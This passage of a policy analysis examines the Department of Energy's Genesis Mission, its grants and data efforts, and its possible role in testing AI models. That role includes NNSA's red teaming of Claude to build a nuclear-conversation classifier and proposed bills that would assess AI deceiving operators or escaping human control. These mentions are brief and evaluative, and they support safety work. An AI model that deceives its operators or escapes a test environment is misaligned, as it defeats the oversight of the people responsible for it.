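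DOE has instead emphasised breadth. Its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) advertised a response from all 50 states, and 16 of the 17 laboratories are involved in the winning projects. This breadth is politically sensible, but it has not yet brought in the extra money Gil wants.

### Fast grants, slow data

DOE has been quick to award grants, opening the call on 17 March and announcing the first winners on 22 July. It received more than 5,000 proposals, which Gil called a departmental record, two and a half times the next largest response. DOE added 18 projects in October, 12 of them larger awards, bringing its first-year total to 297. Fewer than 6% of proposals succeeded, so thousands of teams spent weeks on unsuccessful applications.

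Phase I grants are worth $500,000 to $750,000, which Lockwood considers enough to show only "the inkling of a good idea". Phase II awards run for three years, and teams must include a national laboratory, a company and a university or other non-profit. Partner companies had to sign legally binding letters of commitment, whereas earlier DOE competitions asked only for non-committal letters of support.

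Lockwood could not see what companies would gain from this, but 157 are taking part in the first projects, so many evidently expect some benefit. He also noticed that DOE had publicly advertised for proposal reviewers, and he suspects that most of the usual reviewers had applied for money themselves. If he is right, DOE may have had to judge a record number of proposals with less experienced reviewers.

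The Office of Science has also used "other transactions", flexible agreements that can tie payments to milestones and avoid some of the delay of ordinary federal contracts. IFP thinks they can work very well, but warns DOE not to use them for everything. These agreements are more useful to a company building something to a specification that may change than to a scientist who needs steady funding for basic research.

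Connecting the laboratories' data takes longer. CSIS points out that the laboratories run on different networks and that laws and security rules limit what agencies may share. DOE also cannot move much of the data without others' permission. University scientists who use its X-ray sources often store the results at their universities, and large experiments depend on foreign partners. Even with a presidential order, DOE has to negotiate access with each university and partner.

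A March presentation by the Department of Energy (2026) listed computing centres at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley among the first partners in the American Science Cloud. A department-wide group was then still working out a plan for cybersecurity and user vetting. In November, Gil said that preparing datasets for AI still required "a huge amount of effort".

DOE had unveiled the platform by then, which is a modest achievement for a first year and falls far short of letting a scientist at one laboratory easily find and use data from another.

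The Genesis consortium has grown faster, from about 40 members in July to about 70 in November. Some of the growth probably came from universities, which DOE first allowed to join in July. The number of members matters less than what they contribute, and a memorandum of understanding may commit a company to very little.

### Measuring a doubling

To double scientific productivity in ten years, DOE would need to raise it by about 7% a year, which requires a way to measure it. When members of Congress questioned Gil in December 2025, he proposed tracking computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the models' problem-solving ability, and whether scientists adopt them, but he gave no timeframe. These are reasonable ways to manage a programme, but none of them measures scientific output. For example, DOE could double its computing power by buying more chips, even if scientists made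 no discoveries with them.

Counting activity doesn't measure scientific progress either. CSIS describes a robotic laboratory that ran 688 experiments in eight days, more than a typical doctoral student would run in four years. The robot ran at least 180 times as many experiments per day as the student would, but it clearly didn't advance science 180 times as fast.

Gil made a similar leap when he told Congress that AI already speeds up some work by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and that a rival who adopted it first would be "1,000x better". A speed-up applies only to the step that AI performs. If data analysis takes a tenth of a project's time and AI makes it 1,000 times faster, the team finishes only about 11% more projects a year. To double its output, the team would need similar speed-ups in steps that take half of its time. Preparing samples, waiting for a turn on an accelerator and building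 equipment could easily take up the other half.

CSIS treats the definition of research output as unresolved. It expects AI to increase output at the laboratories but is more interested in whether Genesis improves how American science works. It proposes five tests: whether Genesis sets goals at the right level, brings different sectors together, protects security without stifling openness, evaluates its results, and changes course when something fails.

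On this evidence, Genesis does best at collaboration. The first projects involve 142 universities as well as the companies and laboratories. Its goals draw on laboratory scientists' existing work, but CSIS saw no clear way to choose between agencies' priorities. That problem has grown now that about 15 agencies have joined. CSIS also found that the order acknowledged the tension between security and openness but set out no framework for handling it.

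The two-phase grants are a promising way to meet the last two tests because they let DOE drop failed projects. DOE will have to do so even when a project is in a powerful senator's state.

DOE could also estimate what its awards achieved by comparing teams that narrowly won one with teams that narrowly missed, since the two groups are probably similar. It could follow both for several years and ask independent scientists to judge their results without knowing which teams had won. This comparison would be much better evidence than a count of chips or projects, though it would not show whether American science as a whole had become twice as productive.

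## What the department could contribute to AI safety and evaluation

Testing companies' AI models would cost DOE far less than building rivals to them. Some supporters also think the department's own AI work would make it a better tester. Their case combines several claims:

1. Only people with classified knowledge can properly test for some dangers, above all nuclear ones.
2. DOE has that knowledge.
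3. People who have built AI models are better at testing them.
4. DOE's own AI work would therefore improve the government's testing.

The first two claims hold up well for nuclear weapons but have little relevance to most other dangers. The third is harder to defend because testers may need access to companies' models more than models of their own.

### What DOE knows

Perhaps few people outside NNSA and its laboratories know which details of bomb design are dangerous. Anthropic says the sensitivity of nuclear information makes nuclear risks hard for a company to assess alone. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) argues that AI companies lack national security expertise and that the government is still catching up with their technical knowledge.

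Nuclear weapons are only one danger, though. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a Democratic aide on the Senate Commerce Committee suggested that testing whether a model can design a nuclear or biological weapon might require national security expertise, but that outside testers might be able to judge whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape a test environment. That seems right, since checking whether a model misreported its actions doesn't require a security clearance.

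The law also restricts NNSA, the part of DOE that knows most about nuclear weapons. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117* reproduces a clause that lets NNSA spend its AI money only on its nuclear security missions. Checking whether a chatbot reveals weapons secrets presumably qualifies, but testing it for deception probably doesn't. Agencies outside DOE, such as the Commerce Department, may still use NNSA's laboratories for national security AI research if they pay the full cost and don't disrupt the nuclear work.

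### The nuclear classifier

NNSA's work with Anthropic is the best example of what the department can add. The two began working together in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year "red teaming" Claude, or trying to draw harmful answers out of it, in a secure environment. NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from an ordinary one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level Anthropic was allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

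Testing the classifier was difficult because of NNSA's secrecy and Anthropic's duty to protect users' privacy. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), and NNSA checked the results. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

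That test was quite unlike real use. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful (the 3.8% overall error rate divided by the 5.2% miss rate). In real traffic, nearly every conversation is harmless, so false alarms matter much more. If the test used about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4% could still label them all correctly. Even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

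The classifier flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's traffic. A second tool, which summarised flagged conversations together, identified these as false alarms. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but a spy would probably be more careful, and the dangerous conversations that a filter misses are hard to count.

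NNSA contributed its knowledge of weapons and Anthropic built the software. The project therefore supports the claim that DOE has knowledge companies need, but not the claim that DOE must build its own models to provide it.

### Building models and getting access to them

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) describes its foundation models for nuclear non-proliferation as "critical for assessing nuclear-related risks of external proprietary models", but doesn't explain how. A model inside a secure facility might learn classified material and then grade thousands of a commercial model's answers, saving experts a lot of time. DOE would need a specialised grader for this, which is a much smaller project than building a rival to Claude.

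Experience training models probably helps testers in other ways too. For example, a tester who has trained models will know that a little extra training can bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. But staff could learn much of this by working on small models or adapting open-weight ones.

Access to companies' models is harder to replace. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests these models for the government. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, by the time it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also remain in effect, Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier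 AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

Companies often remove some or all safeguards from the versions of their models that they give CAISI. This is valuable because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, and a determined user may find a way around the refusal. The new agreements also support testing in classified environments. Practicing on Argonne's AuroraGPT would not give DOE the same view of an unreleased Google model.

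DOE can already contribute to this work through the TRAINS taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI chairs. DOE and ten of its laboratories were among the first members in November 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, which uses CAISI's earlier name. Members jointly develop tests, assess risks and conduct red teaming. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. NIST doesn't say who did what in the 40 evaluations, so it is hard to tell how much DOE has contributed.

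DOE also has expertise that isn't secret, particularly about the power grid. In July 2026 its cybersecurity office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory released Stormbreaker, a system for testing language models and AI agents in power systems and the equipment that controls them. Unlike ordinary benchmarks, which give every model the same fixed problems, Stormbreaker lets a tester change one thing at a time, such as the instructions or the available tools, and measure the effect. A tester can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. A utility could use it to find out whether an agent can help defend or attack its network. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) gives no test results, but the method should be more informative than a single score.

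### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

CAISI's agreements are voluntary. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed making tests compulsory and putting DOE in charge. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938; U.S. Congress, 2025), would cover anyone who produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations for use in interstate or foreign commerce.

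DOE could demand the system's code, training data, trained weights and design details. A developer that refused could not release the system, even as open source. The fine for breaking these rules would be at least $1 million a day.

The bill requires developers to take part and hand over what DOE asks for, but it sets no safety standard that a model must meet. Under this bill, a developer could legally release a model even if DOE had reported a serious danger. The sponsors mainly wanted evidence for later laws. In Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, Hawley said the tests would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks".

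Within 360 days DOE would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, which could include licensing. It would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, potentially including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill gives DOE a very wide remit for an energy department. It asks DOE to assess the risk of AI escaping human control, deceiving its operators or helping foreign adversaries, as well as the risk of damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets. DOE has no obvious advantage in assessing the last three. The bill also doesn't authorise any money for the assessments.

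The computing threshold is a more basic problem. According to Jared Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, so the bill would not cover them. The bill would exempt a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations but cover a much weaker one trained with 1.1 × 10^26.

Better algorithms will make this worse. If developers halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would take only 5 × 10^25 in 2027. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

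Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Its threshold is also 10^26 operations, but it explicitly counts later substantial changes to a model as well as the first training run, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the official in charge could raise the threshold but not lower it.

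A narrower House bill, the ATOMIC Act, would have DOE test only for nuclear risks. It would apply to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). Deseret News (2026) reports that the bill also defines advanced AI by the 10^26 threshold, but describes spending and computing as alternative ways to qualify. If meeting either criterion is enough, the bill could cover Anthropic regardless of how much computing its models' training runs used. If the model must also exceed the threshold, most of the 2026 Claude models would again fall outside the requirement.

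Andrew Caprio, an aide to Representative Celeste Maloy, the bill's sponsor, argued that testing the biggest companies would in effect test smaller ones too, since many of them train on the bigger companies' models. This is only partly convincing, because a smaller company's model may retain the original's dangerous knowledge without its safeguards.

### DOE or Commerce

No law or order has settled which agency should do the testing. PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the Hawley-Blumenthal bill as still in the Senate Commerce Committee. A draft AI bill from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office has sections with the same headings, so at least one other senator has taken up the idea. In the House, 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

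| Proposal | Who would do the work | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938, September 2025 | DOE | Very broad | In committee |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | National Security Agency (NSA) leads | Cyberattack abilities | Issued |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Would establish CAISI in law | Frontier models | Draft |
| ATOMIC Act, July 2026 | DOE, including NNSA | Nuclear risks | Introduced |
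| Cantwell framework, October 2026 | NIST sets standards; government and outside groups test | Catastrophic risks | Principles only |

The politics seem to favour Commerce for general testing. Maria Cantwell, who wrote the October framework, is the senior Democrat on the committee that holds S. 2938, and she would rely on NIST for standards. The committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, has called for "independent judges". OpenAI, which is not neutral because CAISI tests it, wants a stronger CAISI as the government's main AI institution, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

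CAISI has its own weaknesses. CNAS expects voluntary information-sharing to fall short as companies have more to lose from transparency. Axios reported that one CAISI director, a former Anthropic employee, was pushed out after four days. CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact in government, which is awkward for a body that may have to deliver bad news. DOE has secure buildings and a large permanent workforce, but it would need agreements or legislation to get the access CAISI already has.

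The ATOMIC Act fits DOE's strengths much better than S. 2938 does. CAISI could continue to deal with companies and run general tests, while DOE specialists, who would have a legal right to see the models, ran the nuclear-related tests.

### Judging its own partners

DOE also buys from and works with the companies it might test. NNSA has worked with Anthropic on deploying Claude in top secret settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer, and companies have pledged $2.5 billion to Genesis. If DOE found a serious fault in a partner's model, it might have to interrupt its own research and admit it had chosen badly.

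None of this is evidence that DOE has softened a finding. A customer that uses a model for weapons work also has good reason to look for the model's faults. But the public can't check classified results, so it would have to take DOE's independence largely on trust.

The NSA's role under Executive Order 14409 has drawn similar criticism. Its director sets the classified standard for cyberattack abilities and then decides which models meet it. The government can ask participating developers for up to 30 days' access to those models before they go to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres that don't depend on AI companies for money. None of the four it names is a DOE laboratory.

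DOE could use the same remedy. S. 2938 does call for independent assessments and blind tests, but only "to the extent feasible".

### A larger target

Bringing AI companies into the laboratories may also attract spies. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* notes that classified weapons systems run on closed networks, but much of the computing around them is less protected. A thief looking for a company's AI secrets there might also find information related to nuclear work. The government could then mistake commercial espionage for an attempt to probe its nuclear systems and respond much more forcefully. CSIS thinks the risk of such a response might deter some attackers, though it makes any attack more dangerous.

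Attackers may also target a less careful partner instead of the laboratories. CSIS cites Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to take sensitive data. Every university or company that joins the American Science Cloud could give such a group another way in. CSIS recommends strict identity checks and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

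This risk is hypothetical, and CSIS doesn't describe a breach of this kind at a laboratory. But S. 2938 could increase it. If DOE used its full powers under the bill, it might hold the weights and code of several companies' best models, which would be a very valuable target for theft. DOE could reduce the risk by testing models on the companies' own secure systems whenever the work didn't involve nuclear secrets.

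### Biology on an automated platform

Genesis may itself create risks that need testing. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a platform combining biological data, powerful models and automated laboratories could make it easier to alter dangerous pathogens as well as to develop drugs. The Genesis order requires strong vetting of outside users but left open who would get access and how the vetting would work.

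The wider biosecurity rules were also unfinished when Genesis began. A May 2025 executive order required the White House science office to revise the screening of synthetic DNA orders and replace a withdrawn policy on dangerous pathogen research. Several of these updates were still missing that December, although two federal funders had banned support for "gain-of-function" work, which can make pathogens more dangerous.

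Even complete federal rules might not reach a private scientist who takes a model or dataset from the platform and does the experiments elsewhere. Open-weight models make this harder to control, since DOE can't vet everyone who downloads a copy or withdraw the model later. DOE could test its own biology models before release, but it would need experts on pathogens, and its nuclear secrets wouldn't help.
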